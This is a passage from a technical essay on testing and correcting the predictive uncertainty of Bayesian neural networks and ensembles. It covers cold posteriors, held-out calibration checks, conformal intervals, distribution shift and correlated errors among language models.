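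In linear regression, a cold posterior multiplies the spread by $T$ without changing the ridge penalty or the prediction. That would help whenever the spread is too wide, as it is in the random-features model when the labels have little noise. But a narrower spread can't fully explain why cold posteriors help, because Wenzel and colleagues also saw higher accuracy. In a deep network, the average prediction also changes with the temperature, so a posterior that is too wide can make the prediction itself less accurate.

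Sampling errors were an obvious possible cause. Wenzel and colleagues tested for them by generating data from the prior of small networks, which guaranteed that $T=1$ would be best on average. With their sampler, $T=1$ did perform best, and the results agreed closely with HMC. On the real image data, temperatures below 1 remained best at every batch size they tried. The small networks had only ten neurons per layer, so this test couldn't rule out sampling problems in a large one.

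The most direct later evidence comes from Izmailov and colleagues, who ran full HMC without data augmentation and found little sign of the effect. They attribute it largely to augmentation, which means training on randomly flipped and cropped copies of each image. The copies carry extra information, but a standard likelihood may count them all as one example, which gives the data too little weight. For this reason, one earlier study counted each image five times, which corresponds to $T=1/5$. But augmentation can't explain the effect in the film-review classifier, which didn't use it. *Dirichlet Scale Mixture Priors for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) also cites a 2022 argument that the effect depends on the architecture and that augmentation doesn't explain it in every model.

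The likelihood can also be wrong because benchmark datasets often keep only images whose labels people agreed on. The labels are then cleaner than the model assumes, so each deserves more weight. *Cold Posteriors through PAC-Bayes* (2022) notes that this explanation, called the curation hypothesis, accounts for only part of the cold posterior effect.

The evidence on the prior is mixed. Wenzel and colleagues found that a typical network drawn from their Gaussian prior assigned nearly all images to the same few classes, which no useful classifier does. The effect also grew with network size. But changing the prior variance didn't remove it, and Izmailov and colleagues found that performance under HMC depended little on the prior's scale.

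These explanations are compatible. *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior* (2021) reproduced the effect with each of the three factors alone. In each case, the ordinary posterior gives the data too little weight. This fits the finding in *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024) that the effect occurs only when the posterior underfits.

The mean-field bias is a further cause, and it can arise even if the prior and likelihood are correct. It doesn't explain results from sampling, but it may explain why users of variational methods so often reduce the weight on the KL penalty. Wenzel and colleagues list published weights from 1/2 down to 1/100,000. Reducing the weight sharpens only the likelihood, while a cold posterior sharpens the prior as well. In linear regression, reducing the weight therefore lowers the ridge penalty and changes the prediction,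 which a cold posterior doesn't.

A single temperature can't correct a spread that is too wide on some inputs and too narrow on others. In the example with two weights, the mean-field posterior needs a temperature of 0.6 to give the right spread on the familiar input and 3 on the unfamiliar one. Tuning the temperature on familiar data would make the overconfidence on unfamiliar inputs worse.

The effect also appears outside classification. *Priors Matter* (2025) reports that colder posteriors improved agents that learn to play simple games by trial and error. It also cites a proof that, under certain conditions, tempering makes no difference to predictions once the sample is large enough, though an overparameterised network may never reach that sample size.

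## Testing the spread on held-out data and correcting it

No formula can tell a user whether one particular trained network's spread has the right size, because the answer depends on signal and noise levels that nobody knows. Labels that the network has never seen can. The procedure has five steps:

1. Set aside labelled cases that nobody uses for training or tuning.
2. Compare the mean squared residual on these cases with the mean predictive variance.
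3. Repeat the comparison within bins of cases that have similar predictive variances.
4. Measure how well the spread ranks the cases by error.
5. Measure how often the intervals contain the label, overall and within groups.

Tuning includes choosing the penalty, the temperature and when to stop training. In the worked ridge example at the best penalty, the correct predictive variance was 0.89 but the mean squared residual on the training data was 0.070, so a test on the training data would make the correct variance look about 13 times too large. The held-out cases should also be as separate from the training data as future cases will be, which may mean holding out whole buildings or the most recent months.

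### Comparing sizes

A squared residual includes label noise as well as error, so step 2 uses the predictive variance instead of the posterior spread. To isolate the error, a tester can collect two independent labels at the same input and multiply their residuals. The noise averages out of the product, leaving the squared error. A tester can also use labels from a deterministic simulation, which have almost no random noise, so some of the cleanest tests come from chemistry, where networks approximate quantum-mechanical calculations.

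With $n$ independent Gaussian residuals of equal variance, the ratio in step 2 has a relative standard error of $\sqrt{2/n}$, or about 4.5% for 1,000 cases. A ratio between about 0.91 and 1.09 is therefore consistent with a correct variance. Heavy tails increase the standard error, to 8.9% if the residuals follow a Student's t distribution with five degrees of freedom. Dependence between residuals can increase it more. If the 1,000 cases come from 20 recordings and the residuals within each are nearly identical, the standard error is about 32%.

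Label noise can hide a large mismatch. Suppose the noise variance is 1, the posterior spread is 0.1 and the squared error of the point estimate is 0.2. The spread is half what it should be, but the ratio of squared error on the labels to predictive variance is only 1.2/1.1, or about 1.09. With 1,000 labels, that is barely distinguishable from 1.

Errors in the predicted variances can also cancel in the overall ratio. If the model reports variances of 1 and 3 for two equally large groups and the true value is 2 for both, the overall ratio is exactly 1, while the separate ratios from step 3 are 2 and 0.67. The separate ratios are less precise because each uses fewer cases. With ten bins of 100 cases, each ratio has a standard error of 14%, and there is a 40% chance that at least one will be off by more than two standard errors even if the spread is perfect.

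Small ensembles can produce a mismatch between squared error and reported variance in these bins by chance. Suppose the correct variance is the same for every case, there is no label noise, and the user estimates the variance from five networks whose predictions are Gaussian. The five predictions will happen to be close together on some inputs and far apart on others. In the tenth of cases with the lowest variance estimates, the average squared error would be about six times the reported variance, and in the highest tenth it would be about 0.4 times. Because this mismatch comes from using so few networks, the way to fix it is to add more networks rather than change the prior.

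Binning by predicted variance can't separate cases that have the same predicted variance but different errors, such as the workdays and holidays in the earlier example. Finding them requires grouping by another variable, such as the type of day, the season or the size of the prediction.

### Ranking has a low ceiling

Users who send the least certain cases for review mainly need the spread to put cases in the right order. The usual measure of this is the Spearman correlation, which is the correlation between the ranks of the spreads and those of the absolute residuals. It is 1 when the two orders are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. Even a perfect spread scores far below 1, because it describes the typical size of an error, and individual errors vary randomly around that size.

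Suppose half the cases have Gaussian errors with standard deviation 1, the other half have standard deviation 2, and the model reports both values exactly. For one case from each half, the chance that the case with the larger spread also has the larger absolute error is

$$P\big(2|Z_2|>|Z_1|\big)=\frac{2}{\pi}\arctan 2\approx 0.70,$$

where $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ are independent standard normal variables. The Spearman correlation over all cases is only about 0.35. Label noise with a variance of 4 would reduce the 70% to 57%.

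A tester can find the ceiling for any model by drawing artificial residuals from Gaussians with the model's predictive variances and calculating the correlation for those residuals. A measured correlation near the simulated one means the ranking is about as good as it could be if those variances were right. A high correlation does not show whether the predicted variances are the right size.

### Coverage and scores

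With 1,000 independent cases, the measured coverage of a 95% interval has a standard error of 0.7 percentage points. In a group of 50 cases, the standard error is 3 points, so small groups can reveal only large errors in coverage.

Haußmann and colleagues stress that this test measures coverage averaged over inputs, which can be right even when coverage at particular inputs is wrong. Intervals that always contain the label for 90% of inputs and contain it half the time for the other 10% have 95% coverage overall. A wrong model can also pass if its intervals are wide enough.

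Intervals can have the right coverage at one level and the wrong coverage at another. Popa and colleagues demonstrate this with five weights, 800 examples and several noise distributions. For Laplace noise, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than a Gaussian, their formula implies that Gaussian intervals with exactly the right variance cover 84% of labels at the 80% level, 94% at the 95% level and 97% at the 99% level.

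Scoring rules combine several of these checks in one number. The *Winkler score* of a 95% interval is its width plus 40 times the distance by which the label falls outside it, so wide intervals and large misses both increase the score. The score helps in choosing between methods but doesn't show what is wrong with the worse one. The equivalent of the coverage test for a classifier is to group cases by reported probability and compare each group's average probability with how often its predictions were right. Haußmann and colleagues warn that the result depends on the choice of groups and can hide failures within them.

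### What tests on trained networks have found

The spread is often useful for ranking errors but too small to match their size. Rensmeyer, Kramer and Niggemann (*On-the-Fly Fine-Tuning of Foundational Neural Network Potentials*, 2025) studied networks that predict atomic energies and forces. They used a prior centred on a pretrained network's weights, sampled eight networks from the posterior and measured how much their predictions disagreed. During a simulation, the program ran a full quantum-mechanical calculation whenever it estimated more than a 5% chance that the error exceeded a limit, then used the result for further training.

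One check of the spread used 1,800 recalculated structures from a simulation of lanthanum manganite. The typical error rose with the predicted standard deviation, which already included a correction for size, and 3.2% of the errors exceeded the limit. But some structures had large errors despite a small standard deviation. In simulations of a second material, the root mean squared error was about twice the uncorrected disagreement, so the mean squared error was at least four times the variance. This comparison is rough because it compares errors from the whole training run with the disagreement threshold near its end.

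*Bayesian Neural Networks versus deep ensembles for uncertainty quantification* (Farris, Artrith and colleagues, 2025) compared an ensemble of five networks with variational methods on 781 held-out structures of titanium dioxide. Each network had 2,642 weights. The table gives the results for energies after training on 1,265 structures. The calibration error measures the typical gap between stated and actual coverage across all coverage levels.

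| Method | Root mean squared error (meV per atom) | Average predicted standard deviation (meV per atom) | Calibration error | Spearman correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of five | 291 | 46 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Mean-field variational | 259 | 115 | 0.27 | 0.28 |
| Radial variational | 466 | 45 | 0.05 | 0.19 |

The radial method, which draws the weights from a different distribution than the mean-field method does, has the best coverage, so a tester who relied on coverage alone would have chosen it. But it also has the worst ranking, and its root mean squared error is ten times its average predicted standard deviation. Farris and colleagues found that it made a few very large errors with low predicted uncertainty. Coverage can be good despite a few such errors because it counts only how many labels fall outside an interval, while the squared error depends heavily on how far outside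 they fall.

They also measured what share of the most uncertain quarter of cases also fell in the quarter with the largest errors. Across methods and datasets, the share was 33% to 55%, compared with 25% by chance. These results are better than they look, because if a quarter of cases had errors twice as large on average as the rest, a spread that identified those cases perfectly would still reach only about 49%.

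Other recent tests also found the size of the spread less reliable than its ranking. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026) examines ensembles that predict a robot's movements. One step ahead, the mean squared error on held-out recordings was 7.6 times what the spread implied, and 174 times for a publicly released model. *TACK* (2026), which predicts how well drug candidates break down target proteins, reports a Spearman correlation of 0.355 for an average of 500 models. For the ensemble with the smallest spread in that study, only 21.3% of labels fell within one standard deviation of the prediction, compared with 68.3% for a correct Gaussian spread. If the residuals were Gaussian, their variance would be about 14 times the ensemble's predicted variance.

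*Ranked Right, Sized Wrong* (2026) finds the same combination in ensembles that forecast river flow. Ordering forecasts by their spread was nearly as good as ordering them by their actual errors, but the spread was consistently too small, especially at extreme flows. Ranking by the spread was only modestly better than ranking by the predicted flow, which needs no extra computation and is a useful baseline for any ranking test. Some of the shortfall in the river and drug studies is presumably due to measurement noise, which disagreement between networks does not include.

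Correctly estimating the overall distribution of errors doesn't guarantee reliable estimates for individual cases either. *Diagnosing Epistemic Uncertainty in Neural Operators* (2026) tests ensembles of networks that solve differential equations. The ensembles reliably estimated how errors were distributed over all test cases, but they sometimes severely underestimated how large the error could be in individual cases.

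### When disagreement equals test error

*Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement* (2021) estimates a classifier's error rate without labels by comparing two networks trained separately with the same procedure. Under one condition, the share of inputs on which they disagree equals, on average, the test error of a single network.

Consider the inputs for which a share $q$ of all such networks would predict class 1 and the rest class 0. Two random networks disagree on these inputs with probability $2q(1-q)$. Now suppose that a share $q$ of these inputs really belongs to class 1. A random network is wrong on class 1 inputs with probability $1-q$ and on class 0 inputs with probability $q$, so its error rate is

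$$q(1-q)+(1-q)q=2q(1-q).$$

The networks' votes must be *calibrated*, meaning that among inputs where 90% of networks vote for a class, 90% belong to that class. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) proves the result under a weaker condition that requires this match only after summing over all classes at each vote fraction $q$.

The disagreement rate between two networks doesn't equal the error rate when the votes are overconfident. If 90% of networks vote for class 1 ($q=0.9$), two networks disagree 18% of the time. If only 70% of those inputs belong to class 1, the error rate is $0.7\times0.1+0.3\times0.9$, or 34%, but the disagreement is still 18%.

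This is the same matching problem as in regression. *It's an Alignment, Not a Trade-off* (2023) shows that, if each vote counts as a probability of 0 or 1, the expected disagreement is the variance of the votes, and the error rate is half the average squared error of a single network. That average squared error is the squared error of the averaged votes plus the variance of the votes. Disagreement therefore equals test error exactly when the squared error of the averaged votes equals the variance, which training does not guarantee.

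Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, point out that calibration can deteriorate as disagreement rises, which is when an estimate of the error matters most. Checking calibration on a new dataset also requires the labels that the method was meant to avoid. Disagreement is therefore a reasonable way to track error between labelled tests on similar data, but it can't replace those tests.

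### Correcting the size with one factor

The final check needs labels that were not used to set the correction. If a user splits 1,000 held-out cases equally between setting the correction and checking it, the ratio in the final check has a standard error of 6.3%.

The simplest correction multiplies every predictive variance by the ratio from step 2. The corrected variance then equals the squared residual, on average, for new cases like those held out. A hundred independent labels determine the ratio to within about 14%, and a thousand to within about 4.5%.

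To correct the posterior spread rather than the intervals for labels, the factor must multiply the spread alone, and estimating it requires knowing the noise variance. In the example with noise of 1, spread of 0.1 and error of 0.2, the right factor is 2. With 1,000 labels, its standard error is about 0.5, and overstating the noise by 10% would reduce the estimate from 2 to 1. Multiplying the whole predictive variance by 1.09 would correct the intervals but leave the spread at about half the error.

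The formula for the factor also has to use the squared error of the ensemble mean. *An ensemble prediction method for forecasting sap flux density and water-use* (2026) instead divides the squared errors of the individual ensemble members by the spread. On average, those errors equal the squared error of the ensemble mean plus the spread, so this factor can never be below 1. If the spread already matched the error of the mean, the formula would double the variance.

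Multiplying every predicted spread by the same factor leaves their ranking unchanged. In *Flexible Uncertainty Calibration for Machine-Learned Interatomic Potentials*, Ho, Ortner and Wang (2025) found a Spearman correlation of 0.386 on a lithium chloride dataset both before and after rescaling. A single factor also can't correct for errors that grow faster than the spread, as in the river forecasts. In the robot study, the released model's standard deviations had to be multiplied by 6.6 to restore coverage one step ahead, and by 31 at a hundred steps. A factor set on short forecasts would therefore leave long ones badly overconfident.

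Estimating the factor during use carries another risk, because the program may request labels only when the spread is large. If the factor is too small at some point, the program stops requesting the labels that would reveal the mistake. Rensmeyer and colleagues deal with this by starting from a deliberately wide spread. They divide the variance by a parameter with a Gamma prior, whose mean after $n$ labels is

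$$\frac{a+n/2}{b+nM/2},$$

where $M$ is the average squared residual divided by its predicted variance. In the lanthanum manganite simulation they set $a=1.5$ and $b=10$, so the variance starts out about 6.7 times wider. After 100 labels with $M=4$, the factor would be 4.1.

A more flexible correction adjusts each confidence level separately, so that the interval labelled 90% is the one that contained 90% of held-out labels. *Bayesian E(3)-Equivariant Interatomic Potential with Iterative Restratification of Many-body Message Passing* (2025) describes a case where no test point fell inside the 90% bounds, although the bounds were wide. This suggests that the predictions were all shifted in one direction, and a scaling factor would have had to widen the intervals greatly to cover the shift. Adjusting the levels restored calibration in that case and helped most of the models, but gave inconsistent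 results for a network that predicts its own variance.

### Retuning the prior and tempering

Of these corrections, only retuning the prior and the assumed noise addresses the cause of a mismatch in the model itself. Fitting the prior and noise scales to the marginal likelihood requires no held-out labels, and in isotropic ridge regression it recovers the correct spread. That guarantee doesn't extend to deep networks, whose marginal likelihood is hard to calculate. A user can instead choose the scales that give held-out labels the highest likelihood, but this requires setting those labels aside and fitting the model again for every setting. The held-out likelihood is much more sensitive to errors in the total variance than to errors in its division between noise and spread. Choosing scales this way also can't remove limits built into the model, such as the minimum noise level of a random-features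 network.

Tempering, the method behind cold posteriors, is equivalent in linear regression to multiplying the posterior spread by a single factor, and has the same limits. In a deep network, tempering also changes the prediction, so the user has to sample again at each temperature and check both accuracy and spread. Tempering does not guarantee coverage.

For classifiers, *temperature scaling* divides the network's raw outputs by one number before converting them to probabilities. It needs no retraining, but it can't correct a wrong classification because it never changes the predicted class.

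### Split conformal intervals

Conformal prediction sets the interval's width from held-out errors, without assuming that the model's variance is meaningful. In the split version, the user fits the model on one part of the data and calculates the absolute residuals on $m$ held-out calibration cases. For a 95% interval, the half-width is the $k$-th smallest residual, where $k$ is $0.95(m+1)$ rounded up. With 100 calibration cases, that is the 96th smallest.

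The guarantee requires only that the calibration cases and the new case are *exchangeable*, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. The new residual is then equally likely to take any of the $m+1$ ranks, so the interval contains the new label at least 95% of the time, however bad the model is. If there are no ties, coverage exceeds 95% by at most $1/(m+1)$. With fewer than 19 calibration cases, the interval is infinite.

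The 95% coverage is an average over calibration sets as well as new cases. Coverage varies from one calibration set to another, with a standard deviation of about 2 percentage points for sets of 100 cases and about 0.7 for sets of 1,000.

Cases used for calibration can't be used for training, and Popa and colleagues measured the effect of this. They used 400 examples with a noise variance of 0.01 and a signal strength of 1. Bayesian ridge regression used all 400 for fitting, while the conformal method used between 50% and 80% and kept the rest for calibration. They repeated each setting 200 times with 2,000 test cases. Both methods' intervals contained close to 95% of the labels. With 10 weights, the conformal intervals were only slightly wider than the Bayesian ones. With 300 weights, they were much wider at every split, and the conformal method's predictions were worse.

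In the limiting formulas for ridge regression, a model with 300 weights has an error of 0.030 when fitted to all 400 examples, 0.134 when fitted to 320, and 0.353 when fitted to 200. The conformal interval should therefore be about 1.9 times as wide as the Bayesian one when 80% of the data go to fitting, and three times as wide at 50%. With 10 weights, the widths differ by about 1% even at 50%.

This advantage depends on the Bayesian model having the right form and enough data. When Popa and colleagues gave Bayesian ridge only 200 or 300 examples for 300 weights, its predictions were much worse and its intervals were too wide. If the noise variance is known, the formulas for 200 examples give a spread of about 20 and an error of 0.35. The penalty was so small that the prior implied a signal of 60 instead of 1, and there were too few data to correct it.

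### Results on real time series

Popa and colleagues also compared the two methods on ozone in Los Angeles, solar power in Alabama, air pollution in Beijing and exchange-rate returns. They fitted on the first 40% of each series, calibrated on the next 40% and tested on the last 20%. Both methods used the same predictions. The first column of figures is the Bayesian model's ratio from step 2, calculated from the paper's reported errors and widths.

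| Series | Squared residual ÷ predictive variance | Bayesian coverage | Conformal coverage | Bayesian width | Conformal width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone | 0.48 | 99.3% | 96.3% | 2.05 | 1.57 |
| Solar power | 1.1 | 94.1% | 94.0% | 0.115 | 0.115 |
| Beijing pollution | 0.62 | 97.1% | 96.0% | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| Exchange rates | 1.6 | 94.6% | 98.3% | 3.98 | 5.41 |

These models had 25 or more examples per weight, so the posterior spread was tiny and the comparison is mainly about the estimated noise. The conformal intervals were better for ozone and Beijing but not for exchange rates, where they were too wide because the typical residual was 46% larger in the calibration period than in the fitting period, then smaller again in the test period. The time order also breaks exchangeability, so the 95% guarantee doesn't strictly apply to any of the four series.

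Two tests also give conflicting results for the exchange-rate row. The Bayesian intervals have almost perfect coverage, but the squared residuals are 60% larger than the predictive variance, probably because the few misses are large. The model could be used to estimate how often outcomes will fall outside the interval, but not to budget for the size of the losses.

An adaptive version widens the interval when the true value falls outside it and narrows it slightly when the value falls inside. Its coverage was between 94.3% and 95.4% on all four series, but it needs new labels regularly during use.

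### Scaling conformal intervals by the spread

A basic conformal interval has the same width everywhere, so it doesn't help a user decide which predictions to distrust. It can also be wider than necessary. On the solar series, a method that gives more weight to past residuals from similar conditions covered 96.1% of labels with intervals half as wide, but its coverage fell to about 93% on ozone and exchange rates.

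A model's own spread can provide this variation. The user divides each calibration residual by the model's standard deviation at that input, sorts the results, takes the value at the same position as before, and multiplies it by the standard deviation at the new input. As Ho and colleagues explain, the same coverage guarantee holds even if the spread is inaccurate. The number of labels needed also stays the same.

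The quality of the ranking determines how useful the intervals are. Suppose the errors are Gaussian, with standard deviation 2 in half the cases and 1 in the other half. With many calibration cases, all three intervals below cover 95% of labels overall.

| Interval | Half-width, large errors | Half-width, small errors | Coverage, large errors | Coverage, small errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 3.3 | 3.3 | 90% | 99.9% |
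| Scaled by a correct spread | 3.9 | 2.0 | 95% | 95% |
| Scaled by a reversed spread | 3.3 | 6.6 | 90% | 100% |

If the predictive spread does not rank inputs correctly by error, scaling it gives intervals that are wider on average than constant-width ones and no better where errors are large. Testing the ranking before scaling avoids this.

The user can guarantee coverage within groups by calibrating each group separately. The groups must be fixed in advance, and each needs enough labels, so 20 groups with 100 labels each require 2,000. Without further assumptions, no method can guarantee useful intervals with the right coverage at every input.

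Separate factors can also improve the ranking between groups. On the lithium chloride data, Ho and colleagues raised the Spearman correlation from 0.386 to 0.420 with four groups. Training a small network to predict the factor from each atom's surroundings raised it to 0.589. The correlation improves because the spread now reflects where the labels show large errors, which a single factor can't achieve. However, the method loses the coverage guarantee.

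Another test used the spread to find the structure with the largest error in each stretch of a simulation. With three structures per stretch, the original spread picked the right one 30% of the time, about the same as chance, and the learned version did so 70% of the time. With five per stretch, the figures were 0% and 50%. Judging by the percentages, there were probably only about ten stretches in the first comparison and six in the second, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

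## Distribution shift and mistakes that all models share

Held-out labels test a network's predictive spread only on inputs like the held-out ones. In use, the network also gets unfamiliar inputs, such as heatwaves, new types of building and questions on obscure subjects, and its spread there depends largely on assumptions that the test didn't check. Even on familiar inputs, if every network in an ensemble makes the same mistake, the spread between their predictions doesn't reflect it.

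### Far from the data, the spread comes from the prior

Consider a Gaussian process in which the covariance between two function values depends only on the distance $d$ between their inputs:

$$k(d)=\tau^2 e^{-d^2/2\ell^2}.$$

A covariance that depends only on the separation between inputs is *stationary*. The length scale $\ell$ sets how quickly the function can change. A few length scales beyond the training data, the covariance with every training example is almost zero, so the prediction returns to the prior mean and the spread returns to the prior variance $\tau^2$.

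Suppose the building analyst takes all four readings at one outdoor temperature and then predicts the building's deviation on hotter days. With noise and prior variances of 1, the spread $d$ length scales from that temperature is $1-0.8e^{-d^2}$. The table compares this spread with the error for two possible buildings. Both have a true deviation of 1 at the training temperature, which stays at 1 in the first building and rises by 1 with every length scale in the second.

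| Distance from the readings | Spread | Error, constant deviation | Error, rising deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.32 | 2.4 |
| 2 | 0.99 | 0.80 | 8.4 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 25 |

At the training temperature, spread and error agree exactly for both buildings. The model would pass a held-out test there in either case, and a correction factor fitted to those labels would be 1. Four length scales away, the spread is right for the first building and 25 times too small for the second. The value of 1 is simply what the analyst assumed before taking any readings. If the prior matched the population of buildings, the spread would be right on average at every distance, but readings at one temperature can't show whether it does. (A mean-field approximation adds its own bias, since it tends to make the spread too narrow in directions that the data don't inform.)

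A finite ReLU network doesn't return to a constant. It consists of finitely many linear pieces, so anyone who keeps moving away from the data in one direction eventually reaches a last piece, where the output is a straight line. Uncertainty about the slope of that line makes the variance grow with the square of the distance. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence*, show that this is too slow for a classifier. With two classes, the reported probability of the first class is approximately

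$$\operatorname{logistic}\!\left(\frac{m}{\sqrt{1+\pi v/8}}\right),$$

where $m$ and $v$ are the mean and variance of the network's output. Far away, $m$ and $\sqrt v$ both grow in proportion to the distance, so their ratio settles at a constant. If the mean is three standard deviations from zero, the confidence levels off at 99%, however strange the input. A network with a single weight setting does worse, because its confidence approaches 100% for almost every direction.

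The missing uncertainty comes from bends that the network doesn't have. Suppose a function could bend anywhere to the right of zero, and the changes in slope were independent, with variance $a$ per unit of distance. A bend at $c$ changes the value at $x$ by $x-c$ times the change in slope, so the variance at $x$ is

$$\int_0^x a(x-c)^2\,dc=\frac{a x^3}{3}.$$

A finite network has a last bend, and beyond it the variance grows only quadratically. Kristiadi and colleagues add a process with infinitely many bends to a trained network's output. This leaves the mean prediction unchanged and adds negligible variance near the data. Far from the data, the added variance grows cubically, fast enough to outweigh the growth of the prediction, so the confidence falls to an even split between the classes.

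This makes the spread large far from the training data without making it accurate. If a regression network's prediction keeps rising while staying three standard deviations from zero, and the true function is bounded, the squared error approaches nine times the spread. With the cubic term, the ratio of error to spread goes to zero instead, so the model becomes increasingly underconfident.

### Flagging unfamiliar inputs and estimating error

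A spread that is too large does no harm if it is used only to flag unfamiliar inputs. The usual measure of how well it flags them is the AUROC, the probability that a random unfamiliar input has a larger spread than a random familiar one. Random guessing gives 0.5. To estimate error, the spread must also be the right size, which the AUROC doesn't measure.

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues made the first large comparison of methods under distribution shift in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019). They distorted test images in 16 ways at five intensities and measured calibration error, the average gap between a classifier's confidence and its accuracy. With temperature scaling, the gap was small on ordinary test images but widened considerably as the distortion increased. Ensembles of ten networks had the smallest gaps under larger shifts. Doubling the number of filters in a single network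 didn't produce a similar improvement, so the ensemble's advantage in this test didn't come from size alone.

They also took networks trained to recognise ten kinds of object and gave them photographs of house numbers. No class is correct for these photographs, so the predictions should be uncertain, and temperature scaling gave the most uncertain ones. A method can therefore flag unfamiliar inputs well and still have the wrong confidence on distorted versions of familiar ones.

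Recent results show the same division. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a review, still treats deep ensembles as the standard but notes that their lead narrows once the individual networks are calibrated. *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026) repeats the image tests with a deep ensemble and measures disagreement by the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which reflects how much the members' class probabilities differ.

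| Test images | Accuracy | Calibration error | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 0.007 | 0.037 |
| Most distorted | 57.5% | 0.206 | 0.176 |
| House numbers | no correct class | no correct class | 0.277 |

The ensemble's uncertainty separated house numbers from ordinary images with an AUROC of 0.924. On the distorted images, disagreement among its members rose almost fivefold, which was a clear warning sign, but the error rate rose ninefold and confidence differed from accuracy by about 21 percentage points.

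Clouds cause similar trouble for models that interpret satellite images. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a temperature fitted to clear images barely changed the calibration error under moderate cloud (0.403 instead of 0.400). For one model, an ensemble reduced the error by 0.026 under moderate cloud but increased it by 0.027 under the heaviest cloud. Replacing the output layer with a Gaussian process roughly halved the overconfidence under heavy cloud at similar accuracy. This fits the theory, since a stationary process becomes less certain away from its data.

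In regression, the best evidence comes from *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026), which tests models on seven datasets, using inputs beyond a threshold in one variable. Under the hardest shift, the width of a deep ensemble's intervals still tracked its error, but the intervals no longer had the intended coverage. The benchmark didn't include rescaling the intervals, which might have restored coverage. Some of the tests are small, with about eight hard cases per run on the concrete data.

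The strongest favourable result comes from a different kind of estimator. In *Towards Out-of-Distribution Uncertainty Quantification for Machine-Learned Interatomic Potentials via Pre-Training*, Schmid, Setzer and Scheurer (2026) trained separate models on large materials datasets to estimate the uncertainty of networks that predict atomic energies. After fine-tuning, predicted uncertainty correlated positively with error on every out-of-domain dataset, including the hardest. Because this required broad training data and fine-tuning, it doesn't show that a posterior spread from a narrow dataset would do as well. A positive correlation also doesn't establish how large the error is.

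### Errors that no member can reveal

Networks can disagree on unfamiliar inputs, but if their training labels share an error, they all learn it. Suppose a meter reads 10% low, so a building that uses 40 kilowatt-hours appears to use 36. Every network learns to predict about 36, and more data make them agree more closely. The squared error against the true use is about 16, whatever the spread. The held-out labels come from the same meter, so the test still passes, and a conformal interval covers the next reading at its stated rate but not the true use. Only a second, independent meter would reveal the error.

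A missing feature has a similar effect. Without the events calendar, all the networks make the same low forecast for conference days, and a tester can find the error in held-out data only by grouping the labels by event.

Language models share most of their training text, so they may make many of the same errors. In *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026) measured how much of the avoidable error in predicting the next piece of text disappears when several models' predictions are averaged. They call this part, which is the ensemble spread, visible, and the rest is invisible to the ensemble. In one family of models, their fitted curves imply that making the models ten times larger reduces the visible part by about 31% and the invisible part by about 42%. Disagreement between models therefore reveals a growing share of the avoidable error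 as the models grow, though the change is gradual and the split depends on an uncertain estimate of how unpredictable text is.

### How often language models make the same mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared hundreds of models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on one leaderboard and 42% on another. Random choices among the wrong options would have matched 33% and 13% of the time. More accurate models agreed more often in their errors, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures.

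Random choice is a weak baseline, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, allowed for this by measuring how often other models choose the same wrong option. Across 38 models and ten benchmarks, pairs still gave the same wrong answer more often than chance, by about 14% of the maximum possible excess. Their baseline assumes that a model is equally likely to fail on every question in a benchmark, so part of the excess must come from questions that are hard for all models. Choosing models whose answers differ in meaning didn't reduce the excess, which was the same for the most and least similar pairs. It was about half as large for pairs whose answers had the least text in common, as measured by a compression program.

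Models from different companies don't necessarily make independent errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 which of two responses was better. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. By the standard formula for the variance of an average, the three are worth $3/(1+2\times0.56)$, or about 1.4, independent judges. Shared difficulty doesn't seem to explain the correlation among frontier models, because adjusting for how hard weaker models found each item left it almost unchanged on the main dataset. However, weaker models may struggle with different things.

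Copies of one model share mistakes even more than different models do. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) had three copies of a model interpret a teammate's behaviour. All three were wrong together between 3.5 and 18.6 times as often as they would be if their errors were independent, depending on the model. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found an error correlation of 0.80 between repeated answers from one model and 0.42 between different models of similar accuracy.

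These pairwise figures can still understate how often all models fail at once. Chen gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models, and every model was wrong on 17 of them (5.2%). A statistical model fitted to the correlations between all pairs predicted that this would happen on only 2.3% of the problems. On 79 graduate-level science questions, at least one model was right every time when the questions were multiple-choice, but all of the models failed on ten questions when they had to write their own answers. Multiple-choice tests therefore probably underestimate joint failure in ordinary use, where models aren't given options.

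A majority vote can even override correct answers from some models. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models which missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. On 98.4% of questions, at least one of the 15 models was right, but their majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

For numerical forecasts, the correlation between models' errors can be used to estimate how far the spread falls below the squared error of the mean forecast. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77. In a large ensemble with that correlation and no average bias, the squared error of the mean forecast would be more than three times the spread. Part of this gap is unavoidable, because an outcome that nobody could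 have foreseen adds a similar error to every forecast.

### Sampled answers as an error signal

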